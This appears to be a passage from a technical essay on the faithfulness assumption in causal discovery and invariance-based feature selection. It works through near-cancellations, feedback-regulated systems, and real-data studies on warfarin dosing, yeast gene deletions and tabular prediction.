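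A theorem about all distributions may also fail in a narrower class. For parametric models, Boeken and colleagues assume that at least one choice of parameters is faithful. The laboratories with unclear readings formed a class with no faithful choice, because the marker passed the invariance test whatever their rates. Such a class is rare among all possible distributions, but that doesn't help someone whose hospitals belong to it.

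### How many statements feature selection needs

Uhler and colleagues count a model as a failure if any partial correlation in the whole graph is too small. Feature selection requires much less, because invariance tests use only the pair of environment and reward. With ten features, the environment and the reward, there are 12 variables and 66 pairs. Each pair has 1,024 possible sets of other variables to hold fixed, which makes 67,584 partial correlations, and only 1,024 of these are between the environment and the reward. A cancellation between two features, for example, does not affect which sets are truly invariant or which pass the tests.

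An algorithm can avoid a cancellation by never running the affected test. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example with four variables. X₀ directly affects X₁, but a cancellation makes the two independent given X₂ and X₃. The algorithm identifies X₃ as downstream and excludes it from the conditioning sets, so it recovers the correct structure although faithfulness fails. Similarly, an analyst who knows that three of ten features were recorded after the outcome can exclude them, which reduces the number of sets to test from 1,024 to 128.

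Knowing the time order would help even more if there were no hidden variables. Uhler and colleagues note that in the three-variable model, an analyst who knows the order needs only three tests, each of a single coefficient, and cancellations don't matter. This doesn't work with a hidden confounder U, because the analyst can't hold U fixed to isolate a single arrow.

Near-cancellations can still occur by chance among this smaller number of statements. Suppose the slopes of ten misleading features are drawn independently between 0 and 1 at each hospital. With 1,000 patients per hospital and variances like those in the marker example, a slope test will often miss differences below about 0.09. Two slopes are that close 17% of the time, so between one and two of the ten features would typically look stable across two hospitals. With a third hospital, all three slopes are that close only 2% of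 the time. Comparing residual variances would reveal some of the misleading features that the slope test misses, but real hospitals resemble one another more than independent draws do, which would make close slopes more common.

### The sample size for one near-cancellation

The exact cancellation with the blood marker shows how many patients it can take to detect a near-violation. At the second hospital the marker reflected the hidden trait with strength γ = 1.5, and both hospitals had a slope of 0.5. If γ is 1.6 instead, the second slope becomes

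(1.6 × 2)/(1.6² × 2 + 1.5) = 0.483.

The cancellation is no longer exact, so it no longer violates plain faithfulness. A test must now detect a difference of 0.017 between two estimated slopes. The variance of an estimated slope is the residual variance divided by the product of the number of patients and the marker's variance. The table shows how many patients each hospital needs for a test at the 5% level to detect this difference 80% of the time.

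| γ at the second hospital | Slope there | Patients per hospital, reward noise variance 1 | Reward noise variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 0.492 | 111,000 | 74,000 |
| 1.6 | 0.483 | 28,000 | 18,000 |
| 1.75 | 0.459 | 4,400 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 0.421 | 1,100 | 740 |

Halving the distance from the exact cancellation roughly quadruples the sample needed. Comparing residual variances requires about as large a sample, around 14,000 patients per hospital when γ = 1.6 and the noise variance is 0.5.

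With 1,000 patients per hospital, γ = 1.6 and noise variance 1, a slope test rejects the marker in only 8% of samples, slightly more than the 5% it would reject if the cancellation were exact. The empty set still fails almost every time, so ICP would name the marker as a cause of recovery about nine times out of ten, even though the cancellation is not exact.

### Benchmarks with built-in violations

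Two recent benchmarks built violations of faithfulness into simulated data and measured how well algorithms recovered the causal graph. Yi, He and colleagues (2025) tested twelve methods in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*. They changed the equations so that wherever one variable affected another both directly and through a third, the two effects cancelled. The table shows the average number of arrows each method would have to add, remove or reverse to correct its graph, for graphs with ten variables and 2,000 observations. PC uses independence tests and assumes faithfulness, GES searches for the graph with the best statistical score, and NOTEARS and DAGMA fit the whole graph by continuous optimisation.

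| Method | Linear, no cancellation | Linear, cancellation | Nonlinear, no cancellation | Nonlinear, cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 12.4 | 13.9 | 17.1 | 15.4 |
| GES | 13.8 | 17.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 2.7 | 12.4 | 11.4 |
| DAGMA | 1.2 | 2.1 | 13.5 | 8.6 |

The cancellations worsened PC's results surprisingly little, although PC is the method that depends most directly on faithfulness. But PC already made many errors without them, and a difference of 1.5 is small when results vary by about three between data sets. In the nonlinear systems, most methods made fewer errors with cancellations. Yi and colleagues suggest that the structure of a sparse graph is easier to infer when effects cancel.

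The good results of NOTEARS and DAGMA in linear systems depend heavily on the scale of the simulated variables. When Yi and colleagues rescaled every variable to have the same variance, the two methods made about 18 errors each, more than PC. Yi and colleagues also tuned every method to the data set at hand, which an analyst who doesn't know the true graph can't do.

*TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study on time series, with ten methods, 33 kinds of assumption violation and about 30 million runs. Three of the violations concern faithfulness: effects within the same time step cancel, delayed effects cancel, or effects shrink towards zero. Each has five levels of severity, so the benchmark covers near-cancellations as well as almost complete ones.

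Averaged over all 33 violations, PCMCI, a method based on independence tests, had an error score of 0.60 (zero is perfect) for delayed effects. Ranking pairs of variables by their correlation over time scored 0.58, and the best single method, VARLiNGAM, scored 0.41. These averages also reflect noise, missing data and hidden confounders, so they are weak evidence about cancellations.

Neither benchmark measures how much an error in the graph harms feature selection. A graph with one wrong arrow out of 20 scores well, but if that arrow connects a shortcut to the reward, a policy that relies on the shortcut can fail at another hospital.

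### Weaker and different conditions

Strong faithfulness rules out weak arrows, which is a stronger assumption than most users need. Zhang and Spirtes also propose the k-Constraint, which allows weak arrows but requires every partial correlation between two variables to be at least k times the direct effect of one on the other, so a small correlation implies a small effect. If k is 0.1, for example, an effect of 0.4 requires every partial correlation between the two variables to be at least 0.04. Uniformly consistent methods exist under this condition too, but they must sometimes return "no conclusion", because a weak arrow elsewhere in the graph can make the direction of an effect hard to determine.

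Some violations of faithfulness involve no cancelling paths. Suppose three fair coins determine Y, which usually equals 1 when the number of heads is odd and 0 when it is even. Y is independent of any one coin and of any two, although all three affect it. Screening features one at a time would therefore discard every cause. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) weakens faithfulness to allow dependences that appear only when the analyst holds up to k additional variables fixed.

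Lee and colleagues' algorithm can also help when faithfulness holds but the sample is small. In a system where Y usually equals 1 if exactly one of three inputs is 1, a standard algorithm found 28% of the relevant variables from 100 observations, while theirs with k = 2 found all of them. With 1,000 observations, both algorithms found every relevant variable. Their method assumes that there are no hidden variables. In other small-sample tests, it also picked up false dependences.

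Weaker assumptions usually leave more graphs possible. *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (2026) examines the two-coin version, where each pair of variables is independent but any two determine the third, apart from noise. Under the weaker assumptions it considers, any of the three variables could be the effect of the other two, so the analyst learns that the variables are related but not which one to change.

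Experiments can replace part of the faithfulness assumption. In *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) require only that changing a variable detectably changes each effect it reaches by a single path. In the three-variable model with b = −ac, changing X₁ alone changes X₂ but not X₃. If the experimenter then fixes X₂ and changes X₁ again, X₃ changes, which shows that X₁ affects it directly. They find this condition much milder than strong faithfulness for linear Gaussian systems. But the experimenter must be able to fix several variables at once, and the theory excludes hidden confounders.

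Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, allow a hidden confounder. Their naturalness assumption is that the strength of an observed association limits the strength of the causal dependence behind it, much as in the k-Constraint. The k-Constraint fixes this limit in advance, whereas they estimate it from earlier randomised trials on similar problems, where the true effects are known. They then carry the remaining uncertainty over to the new problem. A hospital that hasn't run a trial could therefore use other hospitals' trials to judge how far to trust a weak association.

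Naturalness includes two more specific principles, which we can apply to the marker examples by treating the hospital as a variable. The first rules out differences between hospitals that cancel when we average over the hidden trait. The example with exact cancellation satisfies this principle, because patients with the same marker value have the same distribution of the trait at both hospitals. Under the second principle, if the trait and the hospital are independent given the marker, they are also independent when we don't condition on the marker. The example violates this, because the trait varies more at the second hospital. However, the example of the laboratories with unclear readings satisfies both principles, and the marker is a shortcut there too.

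Soares and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on having trials from the same family of problems. Without them, the limit comes entirely from the analyst's prior beliefs. They also use the method only to bound the effect of a treatment on an outcome, so it doesn't yet choose features for a policy.

*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) points out that no principled criterion favors one such assumption over another. For example, an analyst can assume that every zero correlation, instead of every independence, comes from the graph. The two assumptions coincide for Gaussian variables but can lead to different graphs for others, and relying on the wrong one will produce a wrong graph. To choose between them, the analyst needs to know something about how the system produces its data.

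## Systems that regulate themselves

The argument that exact cancellations have probability zero assumes that nothing ties the strengths of different influences together. A system that regulates itself can break this assumption. A thermostat, for example, adjusts the heating to offset the weather. Many machines, policies and organisms work in a similar way.

### A heated hospital ward

Suppose a controller reads the outdoor temperature W and sets a ward's heating H to keep the ward at 20 °C. We measure H by the number of degrees it adds. The ward's temperature R, which the staff want to be high in winter, then follows from

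H = k(20 − W) + M

R = W + H + N

where k is the share of the cold that the controller offsets. M is the controller's own error, with a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, and N is the effect of doors and people, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Putting the first equation into the second gives

R = 20 − (1 − k)(20 − W) + M + N.

A perfect controller has k = 1, so W drops out. A colder day lowers the ward's temperature directly and raises it by the same amount through the heating.

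Two hospitals might have the same system in different climates. The outdoor temperature averages 10 °C at one and 0 °C at the other, with a standard deviation of 3 °C at both. The table shows how many days of independent readings each hospital needs for a test at the 5% level to detect the difference between the wards 80% of the time.

| k | Average ward temperature, mild climate | Cold climate | Days per hospital |
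|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 19.9 | 19.8 | about 400 |
| 0.999 | 19.99 | 19.98 | about 39,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | no number is enough |

With k = 1, the empty set passes any valid invariance test, although the paths e → W → R and e → W → H → R are both open. ICP therefore finds no cause of the ward's temperature, even though both recorded features are causes.

With k = 0.9 and perfect tests, only {W} and {W, H} pass, so ICP returns the weather but still misses the heating. The heating follows the weather so closely that rejecting {H} can take a thousand days or more, and until then ICP returns nothing here either.

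Adding hospitals does not help if they all use the perfect controller. In the blood marker example, each new hospital had to satisfy two more equations by chance, but the controller makes the equations hold in every climate it can handle.

If nobody records the weather, it becomes a hidden confounder of heating and ward temperature. No d-invariant set then exists, but the empty set still passes when k = 1. The heating can also look useless, since its correlation with ward temperature within a hospital is 0.0006 at k = 0.99. Soares and colleagues give the general linear form of this problem, in which a hidden confounder exactly offsets the effect of a treatment. This could happen in medicine if doctors gave sicker patients just enough extra treatment for everyone to recover equally well.

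### When the heating reaches its limit

Suppose the staff decide each evening whether to keep frail patients on the ward or move them to a building that is always at 18 °C. In the records from both hospitals, the ward is at about 20 °C whatever the weather, so the best policy appears to be keeping everyone there and ignoring the weather.

The heating can add at most 30 degrees, so it reaches its limit when it is −10 °C outside. At a third hospital, where it averages −20 °C outside, the ward averages about 10 °C and the policy leaves patients eight degrees colder than necessary. If the second hospital's heating breaks down, its ward falls to about 0 °C.

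A policy based on R = W + H would move the patients in both cases. An agent can learn this equation from the records only because the controller makes errors. If M were always zero, the heating would equal 20 − W exactly, and no regression could separate the effects of W and H. Even with the errors, an agent that compares rewards in the records has no reason to prefer this policy, since both policies keep the patients on the ward every recorded night.

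A policy based only on the outdoor temperature would have no data for −20 °C. But an agent using it could at least detect that the reading was unlike any on record, which an agent whose policy uses no features could not do.

### Controllers that measure the outcome

A real thermostat usually measures the room's temperature instead of the weather. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, points out that a controller that measured only the disturbances would leave every unmeasured one uncorrected. He simulated a feedback controller whose output keeps changing until the controlled variable reaches its target. In terms of the ward, the correlations were:

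| Pair of variables | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and ward temperature | yes | 0.043 |
| Heating and ward temperature | yes | 0.002 |
| Weather and heating | no | −0.999 |

In simulations of this length, unrelated signals often have correlations of up to about 0.05, so the first two values are indistinguishable from zero. The only strong correlation is between the two variables with no direct link.

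Feedback also removes the need for precise calibration. A weak heater runs for longer and reaches the same temperature, so the effects still cancel when the coefficients change, which is why Kennaway calls such violations of faithfulness robust. However, heating and ward temperature affect each other under feedback, and a graph without cycles can represent this only with a separate node for each variable at each moment.

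### Are such balances common?

Steel (2006), in *Homogeneity, selection, and the faithfulness condition*, quotes two critics who think exact cancellation is common in systems that people regulate. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 1999 that people offset the bad effects of things they want or can't avoid, which makes violating faithfulness "one of the ways we minimize damage in our social systems". The economist Kevin Hoover wrote in 2001 about policymakers who aim for exact cancellation: "To the degree that policy is successful, such situations are common, not infinitely rare."

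Steel's example is a city that improves its roads. Better roads prevent accidents but also encourage speeding, and at first the net effect is more deaths. The city then hires just enough police to bring the net effect to zero. Steel argues that a near-cancellation is likely only if there is both selection, a process that pushes the coefficients towards balance, and homogeneity, meaning that little else disturbs them. The city's intention is not enough. He doubts that homogeneity usually holds in societies, organisms and ecosystems, where many uncontrolled factors change the coefficients.

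This is a good reply when somebody calibrates a system once and leaves it alone. If ageing reduced k to 0.95 at the colder hospital, the ward there would average 19 °C, and a comparison with the other hospital would probably show this within a week. The reply is weaker when the system uses feedback, because feedback corrects for the ageing heater. A city that keeps adjusting its police numbers until deaths return to their old level also uses feedback.

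Steel accepts that near-cancellations are a concern in gene knockout experiments, in which biologists disable a gene to see what it does. In some cases, when the protein from one gene runs short, cells make more of a similar protein from another gene, so disabling the first gene may have no visible effect. Both selection and homogeneity are plausible here, because evolution may favour a backup that replaces just what is missing, and laboratory animals are genetically similar and live in standard conditions. In other cases, both genes do the same job all the time. Disabling one then makes no difference because there is too little variation in the other, which nearly every animal has, and not because paths cancel.

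Steel cites published cases of both kinds but gives no effect sizes, so his discussion does not show how close the balance is. A small shortfall is hard to detect. For example, if a backup replaced 97% of a protein and levels varied by 10% between animals, an experiment would need about 175 animals per group to detect the shortfall four times out of five. Disabling both genes would reveal their role with far fewer animals.

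Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, argues that we should expect balance in evolved systems. She compares unfaithful systems to rational numbers. A random draw from the number line has probability zero of being rational, but people use rational numbers constantly because "we don't encounter numbers by randomly drawing them from the number line". Organisms whose internal mechanisms were out of balance died, so the organisms biologists study have coefficients concentrated near the balanced values.

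Andersen's main example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the water's saltiness changes with the tides. The slugs can seal off their outer tissue, and two kinds of ion pump in their muscle cells work together to keep the cells' salt content steady. Andersen concludes that internal and external saltiness are independent over the range the slugs normally encounter. But the biological study she quotes found that sodium and potassium concentrations in the cells fall in less salty water and rise in saltier water, so the example is better evidence for strong regulation than for exact independence.

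Andersen anticipates this objection and replies that a near-balance misleads researchers just as much if they can't measure the remaining difference.

Weinberger (2017) argues in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences* that these counterexamples leave out part of the causal graph. If officials choose police numbers to match the effects of the roads, the facts that guide their decision are a common cause and belong in the graph. In organisms, the missing variable is survival. Running heats the body but also causes sweating, which cools it. Biologists see these effects balance because they study only animals that survived. Survival is a collider, and studying only survivors conditions on it.

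Once the graph includes the missing variable and the data cover all its values, the independence disappears. The effect of better roads on deaths would be visible in cities that hired no extra police. Weinberger's defence relies on the idea that "when paths cancel (for whatever reason) they might not have done so".

For feature selection, the records must therefore include places where the regulator was absent or failed. Records from two hospitals with working heating do not meet this condition, and neither does a sample of healthy animals. Weinberger acknowledges that analysts often lack the necessary variables and can't always avoid selection bias. He also accepts that repeated trial and error can make road improvements independent of later deaths, but sets this case aside because it does not involve two cancelling paths among three variables. His argument therefore largely fails to address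 feedback over time.

### Exposing a regulator

Measuring more often can reveal a regulator's effect. If a cold front reaches the hospital and the heating takes ten minutes to respond, readings every minute will show the ward cooling and recovering, but daily averages will not. In Andersen's example, a process returns to balance within 50 milliseconds, so an instrument that takes a reading every 500 milliseconds would miss the change. The analyst therefore has to know roughly how fast the regulator responds. Frequent measurement may still not be enough, since Kennaway found that some direct causes stayed uncorrelated with their effects even when disturbances were much faster than the controller.

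The controller's errors also provide evidence of the weather's effect. In the ward with k = 1, a regression on both features gives the weather a coefficient of 1, because a warmer day means a warmer ward at a fixed level of heating. About three weeks of daily readings are enough to detect this. ICP still selects no features, because the empty set passes its invariance test.

The regression also doesn't show which way the effects run. The same pattern would arise if outdoor and ward temperature were unrelated and both affected the heating, as in W → H ← R. This wrong graph is faithful to the data, so an algorithm that assumes faithfulness would return a graph in which heating does not warm the ward. *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2008) calls a violation of faithfulness undetectable when some wrong graph is faithful to the data.

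An intervention on the heating can let ICP find both causes, which no number of additional climates could do. Suppose the colder hospital holds the heating at 25 degrees for a few weeks, whatever the weather. The ward then averages 25 °C instead of 20 °C and varies with the outdoor temperature. If we treat these weeks as a third environment, every set that omits W or H fails and only {W, H} passes, so with enough data ICP returns both features.

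Andersen objects that researchers need to know the causal graph to choose the right intervention. This is less of a problem with two features, which an experimenter can fix one at a time, than in a cell with thousands of interacting molecules.

The choice of which variable to change also matters. Kennaway notes that a candle beside a thermostat cools the rest of the room, because the thermostat turns the heating down. Someone who didn't know about the thermostat might conclude that candles cool rooms. But if a variable moves much less than expected from its physical causes, that is a reason to look for a regulator.

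### Unfaithfulness without cancelling paths

Faithfulness can also fail when one variable exactly determines another. Suppose a doctor orders a dose, a pump converts it into a flow rate by a fixed formula, and the flow rate affects recovery. Among patients with the same ordered dose, the flow rate does not vary, so it is independent of recovery even though it is a direct cause of recovery.

When a hidden variable affects the reward, a shortcut can pass the invariance test if it is exactly related to that variable. Suppose a blood marker equals a hidden trait exactly at two hospitals, and the trait averages 1 at one and −1 at the other. The path from hospital to trait to reward (e → U → R) is open, but holding the marker fixed also fixes the trait, so the marker passes. A third hospital whose laboratory reports the marker on a reversed scale would break the relation.

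Steel considers exact determinism unlikely in biology and social science, where most relations are noisy. But a little noise may not be enough to expose the problem. For example, if the trait and the noise in the reward both have variance 1, and the marker's noise has variance 0.01, detecting the difference between the hospitals takes tens of thousands of patients.

Interactions can also hide a dependence, as in the earlier example with three coins. Suppose a disease has two equally common variants. Drug A cures only the first and drug B only the second, and nobody recovers without the right drug. One hospital gives drug A to 80% of patients and the other gives it to 20%, without testing for the variant, and everyone else gets drug B. Half the patients recover at each hospital, so the empty set passes an invariance test although the choice of drug affects every patient. The interaction is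 of the XOR type, because recovery depends on whether the drug matches the variant. The graph has only one path from hospital to recovery, through the drug, so no two paths cancel.

This independence holds only if the variants are equally common. If one variant accounted for 60% of cases, the recovery rates would be 56% and 44%, and about 270 patients per hospital would be enough to detect the difference. In either case, recording the variant would reveal the interaction and let doctors cure everyone.

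*When Dependence Disappears* describes a similar interaction in systems that change over time. In its example, predators suppress the growth of their prey in one ecological phase and promote it in another, so data pooled across the phases may show almost no relation. The paper argues that this doesn't require fine-tuning, because the change of sign comes from the system's own dynamics. But the effects nearly cancel only if the phases carry nearly equal weight. If one more predator changes growth by −1 in one phase and +1 in the other, and the first phase lasts 60% of the time, the average effect is −0.2, which is much easier to detect than an effect near zero. Even with equal phases, prey growth in this linear version would vary more when predator numbers were far from their average, so a test of whole distributions could still find the dependence.

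## Tests on real data: warfarin doses, yeast genes and tabular prediction

Nobody knows the full causal graph behind a set of medical records, so researchers can't directly check whether a feature set that passed an invariance test is d-invariant. They rely on indirect evidence, such as the reward a policy earns in a held-out environment or the outcome of a held-out experiment. A few machines built for testing causal methods have a largely known graph, which allows a more direct check.

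### Choosing a dose of warfarin

Warfarin is a blood thinner for patients at risk of blood clots, and the right dose depends on the patient's genes, among other things. Saengkyongam and colleagues applied their method to the records of about 5,700 patients from 21 research groups on four continents. The records include each patient's optimal dose. They turned the records into a bandit problem as follows:

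- The features are the ten that best predict the optimal dose: four demographic, four clinical and two genetic.
- The actions are a low, medium or high dose, with cut-offs that divide the optimal doses into three equal groups.
- The environments are four clusters of research groups. The records don't name the continent, so Saengkyongam and colleagues grouped the research groups by the racial mix of their patients.
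- The log comes from a simulated policy that chose doses partly at random, favouring doses close to the one predicted from the patient's body mass index.

The paper gives the reward as |Y − m(a)|, where Y is the patient's optimal dose and m(a) is the median optimal dose in group a. An agent that maximised this distance would choose the worst dose. For example, if the medians were 20, 35 and 50 mg a week, a patient who needs 35 mg would yield a reward of 15 for the low or high dose and 0 for the correct one. A minus sign is probably missing, since doses near the optimum count as good elsewhere in the study. The sign doesn't affect the invariance tests, because if a distance has the same distribution in every environment, so does its negative.

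Saengkyongam and colleagues held out one cluster at a time, learned policies from the other three and calculated the reward each policy would get in the held-out cluster. They compared three methods. The invariant method used the off-policy test to find the 20 feature sets with the highest p-values, then chose the three of these whose policies had the highest reward in cross-validation. The predictive method chose the three sets with the highest reward, without using the test. The third method used all ten features.

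All three methods earned similar rewards in every held-out cluster. Saengkyongam and colleagues conclude that the clusters may not differ enough for invariance to matter, and that using the invariant method did not reduce the reward. We would also expect similar rewards if the ten features together explain the differences between clusters, because an agent can then safely pool the data.

This experiment measures only how well the policies perform. It doesn't show whether an invariant set exists, because the method keeps the sets with the 20 highest p-values, however low, and would have produced a policy even if every set had failed the test.

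### Race or a gene

Saengkyongam and colleagues also intersected the accepted sets to look for causes of the reward. With tests at the 5% level, the intersection was empty, which they note can happen when features are highly correlated. They then looked for a defining set, a small group of features with at least one member in every accepted set, and found {Race, VKORC1}. VKORC1 is the gene for part of the enzyme that warfarin blocks.

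An invented example produces the same output. Suppose a variant of VKORC1 lowers the dose a patient needs, and 90% of patients in one racial group carry it, compared with 40% in another. The first group makes up 80% of the patients in one cluster and 20% in a second. Then 80% of patients in the first cluster carry the variant, compared with 50% in the second, so the two clusters have different average optimal doses.

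Holding the variant fixed removes this difference. Holding race fixed removes it too, because the rates of 90% and 40% apply in both clusters. So {VKORC1} and {Race} both pass, their intersection is empty, and {Race, VKORC1} is a defining set.

If a d-invariant set exists and the tests make no errors, one of the accepted sets consists only of direct or indirect causes of the reward, so at least one of the two features is a cause. As with the intersection, this doesn't require faithfulness.

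The result doesn't identify which of the two is a cause or show that race itself changes the dose a patient needs. In the example, race matters only because it predicts who carries the variant. Race is also likely to appear because Saengkyongam and colleagues clustered patients by racial mix. The environments therefore differ in race, and a set will tend to fail if it contains neither race nor the features that explain why race predicts the dose.

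### A planted unstable feature

In a second experiment, Saengkyongam and colleagues created a hidden confounder by removing the two genetic features from the data. Before removing them, they used them to predict the optimal dose with a linear regression. They multiplied this prediction, the genetic score, by a number γₑ that differed between clusters, and gave the agent the product as a new feature. This proxy carries the genetic information on a scale that changes from cluster to cluster, much like the blood marker in the bandit example. The logged policy used the proxy and body mass index.

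The invariant method earned more than the other two methods in most held-out clusters. It also came close to a benchmark that chose the highest-earning sets among those without the proxy. The exception was cluster 3, where it failed to drop the proxy. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest that the proxy's instability across the remaining three clusters may have been too weak for the test to detect.

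The assumptions imply that a set containing the proxy is not invariant across the recorded clusters, but they don't set a minimum size for the difference. For example, suppose the genetic score has variance 1 and the rest of the variation in the optimal dose has variance 2. An average cluster has 1,425 patients, and a test under a policy that gives everybody the same dose can use only about a third of them, or 475. If the proxy equals the genetic score in one cluster, it would have to be about 30% stronger in another for a comparison of slopes to detect the difference four times out of five.

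The selection rule made the failure more likely. After the change there are nine features, and half of their 512 subsets contain the proxy. The rule kept the 20 subsets with the highest p-values, without requiring them to pass the test at a fixed level. It then favoured those that gave high rewards in the training clusters, where the proxy is a good predictor.

The p-values were still informative. Saengkyongam and colleagues divided the feature sets into four groups by their training reward. Within each group, sets with higher p-values tended to have higher reward in the held-out cluster. Much of this correlation may come from whether a set contains the proxy, since the proxy is the source of the instability the experiment introduced.

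The experiment tests whether the method can drop a feature that is unstable by design, not whether faithfulness holds. It also doesn't show whether any feature set was invariant once the genes were hidden. If genetic variants are more common on some continents than others, the path from environment to genes to dose is open, and only features such as race might block it. The benchmark avoids the proxy, but the feature sets it uses may not be invariant either.

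### Deleting genes in yeast

Researchers can test a supposed cause more strictly if they can remove it and see what happens. In 2014 Kemmeren and colleagues published the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked a different gene. Peters and colleagues used ICP on these data to find genes that affect the activity of other genes.

The ordinary samples formed one environment and the deletion strains the other. Peters and colleagues split the deletion strains into three blocks. When they tested whether gene A affects gene B, they left out the block containing the deletion of A, so that they could check the result against that deletion. They also left out the deletion of B, because ICP doesn't allow interventions on the outcome.

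For each gene B, they proceeded as follows:

1. Use a regression method to select ten genes that might affect B.
2. Run the invariance test on the 176 sets of up to three of these genes.
3. Discard the results for B unless at least one set fits well, with a p-value above 0.1.
4. Report a cause only if ICP finds exactly one, at a significance level of 1% divided by 1,479.

They then counted the effect as confirmed if B's activity in the strain lacking gene A fell in the top or bottom 1% of its distribution in the ordinary samples. About 9.2% of all pairs meet this criterion, so that is the success rate of random guessing.

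ICP predicted eight effects that could be tested with gene deletions, and the deletions confirmed six. The table compares this result with the eight highest-ranked pairs from other methods.

| Method | Confirmed, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| ICP, with either of two tests | 6 |
| GIES, a graph search that uses the deletions | 2 |
| IDA, which estimates effects from the ordinary samples | 2 |
| Correlation in the ordinary samples | 1 |
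| Correlation in all samples | 2 |
| Random guessing, on average | 0.7 |

If the pairs were independent, random guessing would get six or more right about once in 70,000 attempts, so ICP did find real effects. But eight pairs are too few to measure its accuracy precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 35% to 97%. ICP also missed nearly all of the effects, since 9.2% of all pairs is more than 800,000 direct and indirect effects.

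ICP's accuracy depended on requiring at least one set to fit well. When Peters and colleagues lowered the threshold for this fit from 0.1 to 0.01, ICP returned 21 effects, of which nine were confirmed. The stricter threshold only removes results, so the 21 should include the original eight, which means only three of the 13 additional pairs were right. The requirement roughly checks whether an invariant set exists. If no set fits, a hidden variable or a nonlinear relation may be responsible, and ICP returns no result for that gene.

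Peters and colleagues say the two unconfirmed pairs could be due to chance, nonlinear relations, hidden variables, side effects of the deletion, or a real effect that the criterion missed. They argue that hidden variables and nonlinear relations should usually cause every set to fail. The blood marker with an exact cancellation is a counterexample, because it passed even though there was a hidden trait. Hidden variables are also likely here, since every relevant gene that the first step omits becomes one.

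The check also depends on an assumption like faithfulness. If a backup gene takes over from the deleted one, as in Steel's knockout examples, the criterion would count a correct answer as false.

For one unconfirmed pair, many of the deletion strains with unusual values for the two genes were in the block that the analysis left out. Peters and colleagues think that splitting the strains into more blocks, so that fewer were left out at a time, might have improved the result. With more varied data from the same experiment, the analysis might therefore have ruled out the false pair.

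*Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues, 2016) is a follow-up article on this kind of data. It presents software for ICP and "some validation" of the method, and concludes that ICP leads to more reliable causal statements. ICP's inventors wrote the article with three colleagues, so it is not an independent check.

The yeast study is a good test of causal conclusions because an experiment can show that they are wrong. It provides little evidence about faithfulness, because ICP can avoid false causes without assuming it, as long as an invariant set exists.

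### Causal features in tabular prediction

Invariance-based selection aims both to find causes and to predict well in new environments. The evidence from tabular data on the second aim has been discouraging.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared feature sets on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had data from several domains, which serve as environments. Nastl and Hardt labelled the features using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A larger set of "arguably causal" features included less certain cases.

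One task was to predict whether a person has diabetes, with domains defined by race. Of the 25 features, four counted as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The 17 arguably causal features also included obesity and diet, which affect the risk of diabetes but may change after a diagnosis. Another six, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, were probably effects of diabetes.

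Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. Within the margin of error, models with all features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the training domains and in new ones. In seven tasks, the causal features carried so little information that models based on them mostly predicted the most common answer. Models with all features also lost significantly less accuracy between domains in seven tasks.

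In all five tasks that had features caused by the outcome, adding them to the causal features also improved accuracy in new domains, although models that used only the effects sometimes did very badly there. ICP returned a feature in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that these results don't contradict the theory. A model based on the causes has the lowest worst-case error if the data contain every direct cause and the domains can differ by arbitrarily large interventions on the features. Nastl and Hardt doubt that typical tables of personal data meet these conditions. If domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, a model should use every available feature, just as the bandit agent could when its features explained every shift in the reward.

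Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random feature subsets for each task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions were all in a task about whether pupils answer a question correctly, and they all left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether a pupil answers correctly, so removing a cause helped. Nastl and Hardt don't explain why, but the difficulty of a skill may depend on how pupils' teachers covered it, which would make the skill's effect unstable if the data don't record the teaching.

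Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that many of the features labelled causal were not stable. They looked at three tasks where the causal features did especially badly compared with the full set. In income prediction, for example, race and place of birth were among the features whose relation to the outcome shifted most between domains, while many features without a causal label hardly shifted. They concluded that either the labels are wrong or hidden confounders are present.

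A third possibility is that the label is right and the full set of causes is invariant, but the comparison finds a shift because it looks at one feature at a time. A direct cause needs to have a stable relation to the outcome only when we hold the other direct causes fixed.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated an outcome of the form

Y = aX + sZ + noise

where X is the causal feature and Z stands for the combined contribution of the other features. They trained models with s = 1 and tested them with s = 1 and s = −1. Using all features was better in the first test, and using X alone was better in the second.

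We can calculate where the advantage changes sides. If the noise has variance 1 and Z is independent of X with variance v, the mean squared error is

1 + (1 − s)²v with all features

1 + s²v with X alone.

The full model is better whenever s is above one half, so leaving out the other features helps only if their contribution loses more than half its strength. If the equation is read as a causal model, these features are also causes of Y, so the simulation demonstrates the value of stable features more than the value of causal ones.

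Nastl and Hardt show that selecting features by their causal labels didn't help on these tasks, and both sides suspect that the assumptions behind such a selection fail there, so they disagree less than it may seem. Nastl and Hardt's comparison of predictive performance doesn't establish whether an invariant set exists in any of the tasks, because they chose the features by their labels and didn't test for invariance.

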